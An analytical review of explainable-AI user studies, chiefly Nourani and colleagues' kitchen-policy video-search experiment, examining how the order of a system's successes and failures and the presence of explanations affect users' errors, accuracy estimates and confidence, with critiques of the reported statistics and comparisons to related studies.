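The query-review experiment found no comparable fall in perceived accuracy. With 118 people, it would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one on the students' expectations, so its size does not explain the result. One likely reason is that participants saw less difference between the video explanations. In the picture study, the difference between strong and weak explanations accounted for about half of the variation in ratings, ten times the share in the video experiment. A box around some grass is obviously a poor reason to call an animal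 a cat, but video segments, lists and scores take more effort to assess. The experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and feedback, so other reasons are possible.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) came closer to separating the two properties. They compared classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and gave users faithful explanations, random ones or none. They also recorded how often users changed their own labels after seeing the classifier's prediction.

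With the 76 percent classifier, which was about as accurate as the video system, users' behaviour showed the most trust when explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random. This result makes Nourani and colleagues' account of mistrust more plausible, although it comes from a different task. With the 97 percent classifier, adding explanations reduced trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that users expected human-like reasoning, while even the faithful explanations reflected statistical associations. If they are right, a faithful explanation that highlights a chopping board could make users trust an accurate onion detector less than they would without one. Neither kind of explanation increased trust in the 3 percent classifier.

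## Strengths first or weaknesses first: the kitchen-policy experiment

The query-review experiment detected no effect of explanations on users' mental models. In 2022, Nourani and colleagues suggested that this was partly because participants had reviewed a fixed set of examples, whereas people need to explore a system freely, at their own pace, to learn how it behaves. In the kitchen-policy experiment, participants therefore made their own searches. People who explore freely may see a system's successes first or its mistakes first, and the team tested whether this order changes what they believe about the system and how much they rely on it.

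Three papers, from 2020, 2021 and 2022, report this experiment. The fullest report is the 2021 paper by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. The 2022 journal version adds a general account of how past experience affects people's use of AI.

### Nine policies and thirty videos

In a tutorial video, a fictional restaurant owner asked participants to check whether her employees had followed the kitchen's policies over the past week. Participants had thirty videos to search, six for each day from Monday to Friday, and each video showed one cook preparing one food. For example, employees could not use pineapples on more than three days a week, and they could cut carrots only on rectangular boards. Participants answered yes or no for each policy, and most policies took several searches to check.

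For the pineapple policy, a user might search for any action with a pineapple and count the weekdays among the matches. If the matches fall on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the staff seem to have followed the rule. But if the system missed a pineapple on Thursday, the staff broke the rule. The system may also mistake another fruit for a pineapple and list a fourth day. The user will then wrongly conclude that the staff broke the rule unless she opens that video.

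Four of the policies involved activities that the system recognised reliably. For another four, Nourani and colleagues explained in 2020, the system often returned false matches or missed videos that showed a violation. The list for strong-first participants began with the four policies the system handled well, and the list for weak-first participants began with the four it handled poorly. Both lists had an attention check in the middle, a rule that employees wash their hands immediately after entering the kitchen. The staff in the videos did not always do this, but someone who answered without watching would probably assume that they did.

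About half the participants saw the highlighted segments, the list of combinations and the component scores when they opened a video. The others saw only the video and whether the system counted it as a match. Everyone used the same search tool, so no group worked without the system.

According to the 2021 paper, the search results also showed different thumbnails to the two groups. Users with explanations saw the most relevant frame of each video, while everyone else saw the middle frame. A relevant frame can reveal a false match before the user opens the video, so any apparent effect of explanations could partly come from the thumbnails. The 2020 paper, however, describes the same search screen for both groups.

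University students took part online, unsupervised, for class credit, and spent about twenty minutes on the policies. Participants in the query-review experiment got feedback after each answer, but Nourani and colleagues mention none here, so these students apparently had to find the system's mistakes themselves. Six of the 116 students failed the attention check, which left 110 in four groups.

| | Strengths first | Weaknesses first |
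|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 28 | 26 |
| Without explanations | 29 | 27 |

A student who guessed had an even chance of passing the check, so a few careless participants probably remain in the sample.

After the policies, participants estimated how accurately the system detected nine components, such as carrots and pineapples. Four were strengths, each detected with over 92 percent accuracy, and five were weaknesses. Participants also predicted whether the system would match twelve video frames to given queries, and rated their confidence in their estimates and predictions. Those who saw explanations reported how much they used each kind and how helpful they found it.

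### Errors, estimates and searches

The main results are below, with confidence and the prediction task left out.

| Measure | Effect of order | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about policies | Fewer for weak-first users: F(1, 106) = 6.55, partial eta squared 0.058 | Not significant |
| Time on the policies | Not significant | Not significant |
| Queries per policy | Not significant | Fewer with explanations: F(1, 106) = 4.94, partial eta squared 0.045 |
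| Estimated accuracy on strengths | Lower for weak-first users: F(1, 106) = 6.24, partial eta squared 0.056 | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy on weaknesses | Not significant | Not significant |
| Reported use of explanations | Lower for weak-first users: F(1, 156) = 4.76, partial eta squared 0.030 | Does not apply |

The difference in errors was about half a standard deviation, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Nourani and colleagues show error rates only in a graph, so the number of policies this represents is uncertain. If users got about 30 percent of the eight main policies wrong, and each error was independent of the others, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 policies, and strong-first users would have made about 0.6 more mistakes on average.

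Explanations had no detected effect on errors in this experiment, although true explanations had reduced errors in the query-review experiment. One likely reason is that users here first had to choose which of thirty videos to open, and a highlight could not help them until they opened the video containing it. In the query-review experiment, users had only one video to judge, and a highlight took them to a scene in it.

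Users with explanations made fewer queries per policy, but there was no detectable difference in time. In 2022, Nourani and colleagues suggested that explanations made users more efficient, since they reached similar accuracy with fewer queries, but called this only a hypothesis. Users may have used the time they saved on queries to study the explanations, in which case they gained little.

The result for reported use is weaker than it looks. Each of the 54 users with explanations rated three kinds of explanation, which gives 162 ratings. The 156 error degrees of freedom show that the researchers analysed these as if they came from 162 different people. But someone who used the segments a lot may also have used the scores a lot, so three ratings from one person carry less information than ratings from three people. A corrected F for the effect of order is roughly

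F = 4.76 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With 54 people, F must exceed about 4.03 to be significant, so a correlation of just 0.1 would be enough to make this result non-significant.

It is also unclear what the ratings measured. Nourani and colleagues described the question behind this result in 2020 as how useful participants found the explanations, but in 2021 as how much participants used them, and reported helpfulness separately. In the 2021 discussion, they wrote that strong-first users also found explanations significantly more helpful, but the results section contains no such finding. More clearly, users preferred the highlighted segments to the lists and scores, for both use (F(2, 156) = 16.70) and helpfulness (F(2, 156) = 9.77).

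### 110 participants or 114?

In 2020, Nourani and colleagues reported recruiting 120 students, of whom 114 passed the attention check. The later papers report 116 recruited and 110 who passed. Each strong-first group is the same size in every paper, so the four missing people all came from the weak-first groups, two with explanations and two without. None of the papers explains the change.

The statistics for errors and for estimates are the same in all three papers, with 106 error degrees of freedom. That matches a sample of 110 people, so the 2020 results probably came from the smaller sample too. But in 2022, Nourani and colleagues reported the result for queries twice, as F(1, 106) = 4.94 and as F(1, 110) = 4.30, both significant. The second version matches a sample of 114, so the team may have analysed both samples at some point.

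For errors, the papers give only the figure that fits 110 people. Adding the four others would make that result non-significant only if they had done about one and a half standard deviations worse, on average, than the other weak-first users. This is unlikely unless the team excluded them for answering poorly. The discrepancy more likely comes from a mistake in the 2020 counts or a problem with those four records.

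### What became of the hypotheses

Nourani and colleagues set out four hypotheses in 2021.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Users who meet weaknesses first will use the system less and rely on it less | Partly supported: they reported less use of explanations, but the number of queries did not differ detectably, and the evidence on reliance is indirect |
| Good first impressions improve mental models, and bad ones impair them | Supported only for estimates of the system's strengths |
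| Explanations reduce or remove the effect of first impressions on reliance | Not supported: no detected interaction between explanations and order in users' errors |
| Explanations improve users' performance and mental models | Not supported: no detected improvement in errors, estimates or predictions |

The 2020 paper already contained the main results but stated only two expectations, that explanations would help users and that seeing weaknesses early would reduce users' confidence and reliance. The hypothesis that good first impressions improve mental models appeared in print only after the result that supports it. The team may have had it from the start and left it out of a short paper, but readers cannot treat it as a prediction made before the results were known.

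The experiment had little statistical power to detect whether explanations reduce the effect of order. With these group sizes, the interaction would be significant only if the gap in errors between the two orders differed by at least about 0.76 standard deviations between users with and without explanations. If the gap had been 0.85 standard deviations without explanations and 0.12 with them, explanations would have removed most of the effect in this sample, but the interaction would still not have been significant.

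Roy and colleagues wrote in 2021 that skewed first impressions can affect trust, reliance and understanding whether or not users see explanations. The data do not establish that these effects are independent of explanations, because the experiment could easily have missed a large reduction. The data also do not support the opposite claim. Nourani and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explanations temper the uncritical attitude of users who see the system's strengths first and lead to more accurate mental models, but they reported no interaction between explanations and order for errors, and no improvement in users' estimates or predictions.

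### From more errors to automation bias

Nourani and colleagues described the same data on errors in stronger terms over time. In 2020, they wrote that first impressions "could lead to an effect of automation bias". In 2021, they called the results "a clear example of users making more errors due to automation bias", and in 2022 they wrote of "blind overreliance".

The argument has four premises:

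1. Meeting the system's strengths first caused users to make more errors.
2. The extra errors came from accepting the system's wrong outputs.
3. Users accepted those outputs because the system had made a good first impression.
4. In accepting them, users favoured the system over contrary evidence or their own checking.

There is reasonable evidence that order affected errors. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two orders, and the p-value is about 0.012. However, they tested about ten measures and mention no correction for multiple tests, so the result could be due to chance. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. Order also affected estimates of the system's strengths, which makes it less likely that order had no effect at all.

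The kitchen-policy papers give only indirect evidence that users accepted more wrong outputs, because they report users' errors but not their agreement with the system. A user could get the pineapple policy wrong by accepting a false match, rejecting a correct one, miscounting the weekdays or misreading the rule. The query-review experiment reported both agreement and error, which together gave separate counts of wrong answers accepted and right ones rejected.

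Separate error rates for policies about the system's strengths and policies about its weaknesses would help show whether strong-first users overrelied on it. On a policy about strengths, accepting the system's outputs usually leads to the right answer. If these users overrelied on the system, their extra errors should mostly be on policies about weaknesses, and their wrong answers should be the ones they would reach by accepting its outputs. Extra errors on policies about strengths would point to another cause. The researchers recorded every answer but published only the overall error rate.

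All participants could hardly avoid some overreliance, because they did not have time to watch everything. Thirty videos of about two minutes each make an hour of footage, and participants spent about twenty minutes on nine policies, or little more than two minutes per policy. They could open some matches and skim them. Nourani and colleagues expected them to overlook many missed matches especially, because the list of non-matching videos was usually longer. The argument holds only if strong-first users accepted more wrong outputs than weak-first users did, and the papers do not show this directly.

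The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a good first impression from the effect of when users reached the hard policies. Strong-first users reached these policies, which concerned the system's weaknesses, at the end of the task, when they may have been tired or in a hurry to finish. Suppose that users get 40 percent of the hard policies wrong when fresh and 55 percent when tired, and 10 percent of the easy ones wrong at any time. Weak-first users would then make 4 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.10 = 2.0 errors on average, and strong-first users 4 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.55 = 2.6. Fatigue alone would then produce an order effect of roughly the size estimated above.

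Users are unlikely to become so tired in twenty minutes, though unsupervised students working for credit might well lose interest. Practice would have the opposite effect, since strong-first users had already checked several policies by the time they reached the hard ones. If practice mattered more than fatigue, the reported difference understates the effect of first impressions. A better design would vary only the early policies and then give everyone the same hard policies in the same positions.

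Participants also did not have to follow the order of the list. In pilot tests, people generally worked from top to bottom, and the tutorial video encouraged this by doing the same. Nourani and colleagues do not report how many participants followed the order. Those who did not would have made the two groups more alike, which would tend to hide an order effect rather than create one.

A greater uncertainty is whether participants formed the intended impressions. A weak-first user who accepted every false match would have noticed no weakness and might have thought the system excellent. Participants gave their opinions of the system only at the end, so the researchers could not check what they thought after the first four policies.

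The final premise, that users favoured the system over contrary evidence or their own checking, also lacks direct support. If strong-first users had checked less, they might have finished sooner or run fewer queries, but the groups did not differ significantly in either. The number of queries matters because searching again is one way to check the system. For example, a user who suspects the system missed something can search for any action with a pineapple instead of only cutting one.

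The lack of a difference in queries is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 claim by Nourani and colleagues that weak-first users abandoned the system's support and tried to do the task without it. Users who did so should have made far fewer queries. The test could have missed a moderate difference, but not widespread abandonment of the search tool.

Reported use of explanations is the only indicator of behaviour that differed between the groups, and it could mean either more reliance or more checking. Nourani and colleagues interpret the higher use among strong-first users as greater reliance on the system. But opening a highlighted segment is also the quickest way to check a match, and a user who trusts the system blindly has no need to look at its reasons. Records of which videos and segments participants played, and for how long, would be better evidence of how much they checked.

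Even if strong-first users did check less, they may have been responding sensibly to what they had seen. Someone who has opened twenty matches and found them all correct has good reason to open fewer of the next twenty, especially when time is short. She does not know that the researchers put the system's weaknesses in the second half. If she then accepts a false match, she is overrelying on the system, but only because she saw a misleading sample of its performance. Continuing to accept matches after finding several false ones would be better evidence of automation bias.

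First impressions may still have caused the extra errors. Strong-first users thought more highly of the system's strengths even at the end of the task, and people who think well of a system may check it less. But fatigue and differences in attention could also explain the errors, and none of these explanations requires automation bias.

### Did strong-first users understand the system better?

Nourani and colleagues conclude that strong-first users made more errors but formed a better mental model of the system's strengths. This is surprising, because understanding a system better should help people use it. Their evidence for the better mental model is that strong-first users gave higher accuracy estimates for the four components that the system detected well. The true figures were all above 92 percent, so users could overestimate them by less than 8 points but underestimate them by much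 more. Anyone who gives higher estimates for such components will therefore usually seem to understand the system better.

Suppose the system is right 95 percent of the time about carrots and 50 percent about pineapples. One user estimates its accuracy at 85 percent for both, and another at 70 percent.

| | Estimate for both | Error on carrots | Error on pineapples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 85% | 10 points too low | 35 points too high |
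| Second user | 70% | 25 points too low | 20 points too high |

The first user is closer on carrots and further off on pineapples. This user has a higher opinion of the system, but neither user has the better mental model, because neither has noticed that the system is better with carrots.

If strong-first users had a better overall opinion of the system, they should also have given higher estimates for its weaknesses. The researchers detected no such difference, which supports their view that strong-first users had learned something specific about the system's strengths. This support is weak because an observed difference of up to nearly 0.4 standard deviations would have been non-significant, and the difference on strengths was only about 0.5. To show that order affected the two kinds of estimate differently, the researchers would have to compare the effects directly, and they do not report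 such a test.

Nourani and colleagues offer another reason why the two groups did not differ on weaknesses. Participants probably overlooked many of the system's missed matches, so both groups may have had a poor idea of its weaknesses. But this explanation fits the measure badly, because users' estimates were compared with the system's positive predictive value (the share of its matches that are correct), which missed matches do not affect.

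For example, if pineapples appear in ten videos and the system finds four of them with no false matches, its positive predictive value is 100 percent. A user who notices the six missed videos might reasonably estimate its accuracy at 40 percent, since users were asked how accurately the system detected the component. On the researchers' measure, her estimate would be 60 points too low. A user who overlooked the missed videos and answered 100 percent would have a perfect score. Overlooking missed matches could therefore improve a user's score, so the results for weaknesses are poor evidence of who understood those weaknesses.

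Nourani and colleagues also propose that strong-first users learned more about the system's strengths because they used the explanations more. But about half of the strong-first users had no explanations. If explanations were the reason, order should have affected estimates more among users who had them, and the researchers report no such interaction. They also found no overall effect of explanations on the estimates.

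The lower estimates of weak-first users are better evidence of a lasting first impression. Although these users saw the system's strengths last, they still rated them lower than strong-first users did, as primacy predicts. But participants chose their own searches and videos, so the groups may not have seen the same evidence. A user who found false matches early might open more videos, find more mistakes and lower all her estimates without giving extra weight to what she saw first.

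A simpler explanation of the main results is that strong-first users had a more favourable view of the system without understanding it better. That view would make their estimates more accurate where the system was good and could make them less careful where it was bad, which would explain why they made more errors but estimated the system's strengths better. Two unpublished results could test this explanation. Participants estimated the system's overall accuracy at the end, but none of the three papers reports those estimates. If strong-first users had a more favourable view, their estimates should be higher. The researchers could also subtract each user's average estimate for the weaknesses from their average for the strengths. If strong-first users did understand the system better, this gap should be closer to the true gap for them than for weak-first users.

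## Did explanations make users overconfident about predicting the system?

Explanations had no detected effect on users' errors in the kitchen-policy experiment, but they affected users' confidence that they could predict the system. In the prediction task, participants guessed whether the system would match each of twelve video frames to a query and marked each guess as low or high confidence.

Users who saw explanations marked more of their predictions about the system as high confidence but did not predict it any better. Nourani and colleagues conclude that explanations may make people wrongly believe they understand how a model works.

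### Which users were more confident

Average accuracy was 59.9 percent with explanations and 60.1 percent without, or about seven correct predictions out of twelve each. This null result is fairly precise, unlike most in these experiments. A 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from 5 percentage points worse with explanations to 5 points better, so explanations are unlikely to have changed the average score on these twelve frames by even one prediction.

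Users were more confident with explanations (F(1, 106) = 4.12, p < 0.05), but the size of the difference depended on the order of the policies (F(1, 106) = 5.20, p < 0.05). Three of the pairwise differences between the four groups were significant.

| More confident | Less confident | p |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths first, without explanations | Weaknesses first, without explanations | < 0.05 |
| Strengths first, with explanations | Weaknesses first, without explanations | < 0.05 |
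| Weaknesses first, with explanations | Weaknesses first, without explanations | < 0.01 |

The less confident group in every row is the 27 people who saw the system's weaknesses first and received no explanations. The researchers report no significant differences among the other three groups.

The F values also allow an estimate of the effect of explanations for each order. Averaged over the two orders, explanations raised confidence by about 0.39 standard deviations, and the effect was about 0.87 standard deviations larger for weak-first users than for strong-first users. The effect was therefore about 0.39 + 0.87/2 = 0.82 standard deviations for weak-first users and 0.39 − 0.87/2 = −0.05 for strong-first users. The estimate for strong-first users is uncertain by about half a standard deviation either way, but it is not evidence that explanations made them more confident.

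One interpretation is that early failures lower people's confidence in predicting the system unless explanations prevent it. Suppose a user searches for pineapples and opens a match that shows a mango. Without an explanation, she learns only that the system was wrong. If an explanation highlights the mango and shows a high score for "pineapple", she decides that the system confuses the two. The failure now seems to make sense, so she still feels able to predict the system, although one error may not have taught her much about it.

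Nourani and colleagues instead suggest that users become overconfident if they either see the system's explanations or see its strengths before its weaknesses. On this view, the 27 less confident users had a normal level of confidence, and everyone else's was inflated. The experiment cannot show which interpretation is right because nobody rated their confidence before the task, and no group saw strengths and weaknesses in a mixed order.

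Under either interpretation, the order of the policies affected confidence among users without explanations but had no detectable effect among users with them. Explanations therefore reduced the effect of first impressions on confidence in predictions, although Nourani and colleagues write that explanations alone cannot overcome the bias that first impressions create. Their claim may still be true of users' errors.

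In 2022, Nourani and colleagues also reported the same confidence results when they separated predictions about the system's strengths from predictions about its weaknesses. Early failures seem to have lowered confidence generally, not just for the components that caused them. But with only twelve predictions to divide, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

The average effect of explanations is also less certain than the interaction with order. Nourani and colleagues report an F of 4.12 and a partial eta squared of 0.035, but that F gives a partial eta squared of 0.037. A value of 0.035 would correspond to an F of about 3.84, just below the 3.93 needed for significance. At least one of the two reported figures must be slightly wrong, and if it is the F, the effect may not be significant.

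Users also rated their confidence, again as low or high, in their estimates of how accurately the system detected components such as carrots. For the system's strengths, weak-first users were less confident in their estimates than strong-first users, though the difference was barely significant (F(1, 106) = 3.94, p < 0.05). Their estimates were also less accurate, so their lower confidence was justified. For the system's weaknesses, neither order nor explanations had a detectable effect on confidence. Nourani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users with good first impressions are overconfident about the weaknesses as well as the strengths.

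Explanations had no detected effect on users' confidence in their estimates for the system's strengths either. If explanations had made users feel that they generally understood the system, that confidence would probably have risen too.

### Was it overconfidence?

Nourani and colleagues argue that users were overconfident because they were fairly confident in predictions that were about as good as guessing. In their discussion, they put average accuracy at around 50 percent in all conditions, but in their results they report 60 percent, which they describe as barely better than guessing.

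Averages near 60 percent would be extremely unlikely if the users had all tossed coins. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the 54 users with explanations, it is 0.127/√54 = 0.0173, so their average was (0.599 − 0.5)/0.0173 = 5.7 standard errors above 50 percent. For the 56 users without explanations, it is 0.148/√56 = 0.0198, and their average was 5.1 standard errors above.

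But a user could score above chance with little understanding of the system. If the system matched only four of the twelve frames, for example, a user who answered "no match" every time would get eight right, or 67 percent, and beat the average participant. Users had some reason to lean towards "no match", because most searches in the main task returned fewer matches than non-matches. If the system matched six frames, the same strategy would score only 50 percent.

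A user could do just as well by assuming that the system is always right. If the system was right about eight of the twelve frames, a user who made this assumption and judged every frame correctly would also score 67 percent. If it was right about only six, she would score 50 percent, and a score of 60 percent would suggest that users had learned something about its mistakes. Nourani and colleagues do not report how many frames the system matched or how many it got right, so it is unclear how much understanding a score of 60 percent represents.

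Most users probably had a similar, modest ability to predict these frames. The standard deviations suggest that the average of 60 percent did not come from a few users who understood the system well and many who guessed. If every user had a 60 percent chance of being right on each frame, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/12) = 0.141, close to the observed 0.127 and 0.148. If a quarter of users had been right 90 percent of the time and the rest had guessed, the standard deviation would have been about 0.22.

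The claim that users were fairly confident is harder to check, because the researchers show the level of confidence only in graphs, which plot the share of predictions that users marked as "high". Comparing this share with accuracy doesn't measure overconfidence, because the share doesn't show how likely users thought they were to be right. For example, a user who thinks she has a 65 percent chance of being right each time might reasonably mark every prediction "high". If she gets 60 percent right, she is overconfident by only five points, although her share is 100 percent.

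### What would show overconfidence

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, they should be right on about 80 percent of the predictions they make with 80 percent confidence. To measure calibration, researchers need users to state their confidence as a probability. With two possible answers, it ranges from 50 percent, for a pure guess, to 100 percent.

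Ratings of "low" or "high" confidence are not enough to show whether users are overconfident. In an invented example, users are right 60 percent of the time with or without explanations, but those with explanations choose "high" more often.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Predictions marked "high" | 40% | 60% |
| Average confidence if "low" means 60% and "high" means 90% | 72% | 78% |
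| Average confidence if "low" means 50% and "high" means 65% | 56% | 59% |

The same recorded ratings could mean that explanations worsened or improved the match between users' confidence and their accuracy, depending on what percentages "low" and "high" stand for. If they mean 60 and 90 percent, both groups are overconfident, by 12 points without explanations and 18 points with them, so explanations increased overconfidence. If they mean 50 and 65 percent, both groups are slightly underconfident, and explanations brought confidence closer to accuracy.

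If users had stated their confidence as percentages, the researchers could also have checked accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose users who saw explanations had been 90 percent confident in each of 60 predictions, but 38 were right. Their accuracy would have been 63 percent, so they would have been clearly overconfident. To attribute this to the explanations, the researchers would also have to show that users without explanations were less overconfident.

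The existing data could still be used to check whether users were right more often when they chose "high" than when they chose "low". If they were, their confidence was of some use in judging which predictions to trust. If explanations led users to choose "high" more often but to be right less often when they did, that would be concerning even without percentages. Nourani and colleagues recorded the rating and the answer for every prediction but do not report this comparison.

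The experiment does support the conclusion that explanations raised average confidence without a detectable change in accuracy, and that the increase came from weak-first users. If two groups are equally accurate but differ in confidence, at least one of them must be miscalibrated, provided both use the ratings in the same way. The users with explanations may have been overconfident, or the weak-first users without explanations may have been underconfident. The papers also give accuracy only for all users with explanations and all users without them. Among weak-first users, accuracy with and without explanations may have differed by several points without the difference reaching significance.

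### The illusion of explanatory depth

Nourani and colleagues' suspicion resembles what the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. People often think they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works until they have to explain it. One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. The cooking system's explanations could encourage the same mistake, since they name the actions and objects the system detected but do not show how it detected them.

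In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of a classifier create this illusion. Participants played private lenders on a website where people ask for loans. A model estimated the risk that each applicant would miss a payment, using seven facts such as credit history and number of dependents. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and its predictions were 83 percent accurate on loan requests not used to train it.

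The explanations used SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Participants saw a table of sixteen loan requests, with facts that raised the predicted risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. They could also load new requests or invent one to see how the model responded. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

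Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages. The researchers told them that 1 meant knowing which facts the model used, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the effect of each value and how the facts interact.

| Stage | Average rating on a call | Average rating online |
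|---|---|---|
| After trying to understand the model without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants' ratings rose by 0.42 points on average after they saw explanations (p < 0.01). But they had also spent longer with the model by then, and no comparison group spent the same time without explanations, so some of the rise may come from practice.

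On the test, participants averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight on a call and 2.66 online. Random guessing would average 1.86, because six questions had five options and two had three. Participants had learned something, but not much. Nobody took a test before seeing the explanations, so it is unclear whether participants' sense of understanding rose more than their actual understanding.

The best evidence for an illusion of understanding is that ratings dropped after participants on a call wrote their accounts of the model. Of these participants, 48 percent lowered their rating at this stage, before anyone had told them how well they understood the model. Explaining it apparently made them notice gaps in their knowledge. Online participants wrote for about seven minutes, compared with eleven for those on a call, and their average rating did not fall significantly.

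The drop in ratings after the results is larger online but harder to interpret. Participants learned how many of their eight answers matched the model's, and 67 percent of those online lowered their rating. Even online participants with five right answers tended to lower theirs, although five is far better than chance. They may have compared themselves with a perfect score without realising how hard the test was. Participants who gave a rating of 4 had also claimed only to understand which facts matter most, and someone could understand that but still fail to place an applicant's risk in the right fifth of the scale.

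Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations and at 3.64 by the end. This suggests that they had overestimated their understanding from the start, and that explanations at most added to that overestimate.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how local explanations can mislead. They tended to remember striking cases and turn them into rules. Some concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, without noticing that another fact, such as the applicant's gender, also mattered. A kitchen-policy user could make a similar mistake by concluding from a single case involving a mango that the system confuses mangoes with pineapples.

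Chromik and colleagues' loan study also helps explain why the kitchen-policy users may have remained confident. Online participants in the loan study kept their high ratings until they saw their results. The students in the kitchen-policy study worked under similar conditions. They were online and unsupervised, and that study's researchers do not mention asking them to explain the system or telling them which predictions were right.

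### Felt and actual understanding in newer studies

More recent experiments also find that explanations can increase people's sense of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants interpreted charts that explain a model's predictions. When a language model added an explanation of the chart, they rated their own understanding about 0.35 points higher (95% interval 0.27 to 0.43). These ratings don't measure whether they actually understood the charts better.

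Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, measured actual understanding. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from a model and saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. One kind showed how much each feature of a house mattered. The other two were counterfactuals, which describe how a house would have to differ for the model's prediction to change. A point counterfactual gives one such alternative, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature.

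When participants could see the model's prediction, those given interval counterfactuals estimated the true price better than those given no explanations. Participants then tried to guess what the model would predict for new houses, without seeing its predictions. No kind of explanation significantly improved these guesses. In the query-review experiment, too, explanations helped people with the case they were looking at but did not detectably help them predict the system.

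Röber and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they understood the model. But they note that users in earlier studies consistently rated point counterfactuals as useful or satisfying, while tests of users' actual understanding gave mixed results.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both how well participants felt they understood a simulated AI and how well they actually understood it. Two hundred participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and the explanation highlighted all or part of that stretch. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to find the right one. After twenty practice trials with feedback, they made twenty predictions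 without feedback. Half the lines belonged to each class, so always giving the same answer would score exactly 50 percent. This baseline is certain, unlike the one in the kitchen-policy experiment.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

With poorly placed highlights, average accuracy was close to chance and no participant got more than 75 percent right, yet well over a third said they understood how the AI worked. Many of them were probably mistaken. Every participant saw highlights, so the experiment cannot show that explanations caused this belief. People with no explanations might have said the same, as the online participants in the loan study did.

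Of the 51 participants shown perfectly placed highlights, 23 got at least 80 percent of their predictions right, but many others stayed near chance. Among the 23, ratings of the explanations, including how well they helped participants understand the AI, had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy (0.21 to 0.33). Among the other 28, the correlations were close to zero (−0.15 to 0.10). Baer and colleagues warn that these small groups give imprecise estimates. If the pattern holds more widely, people's sense of understanding is least informative when they predict a system poorly, as the kitchen-policy users did, at 60 percent.

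## Early and late errors in other tasks: does the order effect hold?

In the kitchen-policy experiment, users who saw the system's strengths first made more errors and rated those strengths higher. Researchers have also placed system errors at the beginning or end of different tasks, such as naming insects and finding faces in blurred photographs. Their results are easier to interpret if we know how the order of errors should affect a user who learns from every case.

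### How order can change an estimate

Suppose a user keeps a running estimate of the system's accuracy. After each case she compares the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) with her estimate, and moves the estimate by some fraction of the difference. If E is the estimate, x the result and s the fraction, or step, then after case k

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + sₖ × (xₖ − Eₖ₋₁)

With a step of 1/k, the first case replaces whatever she believed before, the second moves her estimate halfway to the new result, the third moves it a third of the way, and so on. Her estimate always equals the share of right answers so far, so the order of those cases doesn't affect it. Case j enters with a weight of 1/j, and each later case k multiplies that weight by (k − 1)/k. After n cases, the later factors multiply to j/n, so every case has a weight of 1/n.

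With a constant step of 0.2, each new case reduces the weight of all earlier cases by a fifth, so late cases count most. With a step that shrinks faster than 1/k, such as 1/k², early cases count most. Eight cases, four right and four wrong, are enough to show the difference.

| Step | Right answers first | Wrong answers first | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 50% | 50% | None |
| Always 0.2, from a starting estimate of 50% | 33% | 67% | Recency |
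| 1/k² | 90% | 10% | Primacy |

In the last row, the user who sees four right answers first is at 100 percent before the first failure. Her step at that failure is only 1/25, and the four failures together bring her down by ten points.

A user can learn slowly without showing primacy. If she has worked with a similar system, she may start with a belief that she weights as heavily as ten cases. Her steps are then 1/11, 1/12, 1/13 and so on, so she changes her mind slowly, but the order of the new cases still makes no difference. In general, order has no effect when the reciprocal of the step grows by exactly one with each case. Primacy occurs when it grows by more than one, and recency when it grows by less.

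Giving more weight to recent cases can also be sensible if the developers may have changed the system halfway through, because the early cases may not show how the current system performs.

### When psychologists expect primacy or recency

The belief-adjustment model of psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) is a well-known account of order effects. In this model, people adjust their current belief with each new piece of evidence, by an amount that depends on how strong that belief is. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast effect, in which bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and good news raises it less.

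The constant-step rule above has the same property. At an estimate of 90 percent and a step of 0.2, a failure lowers the estimate by 18 points and a success raises it by 2. Failures therefore lower the estimate most after a run of successes, which produces a recency effect. If every outcome is a success, order makes no difference, because two successes with steps a and b multiply the distance to 100 percent by (1 − a)(1 − b) in either order.

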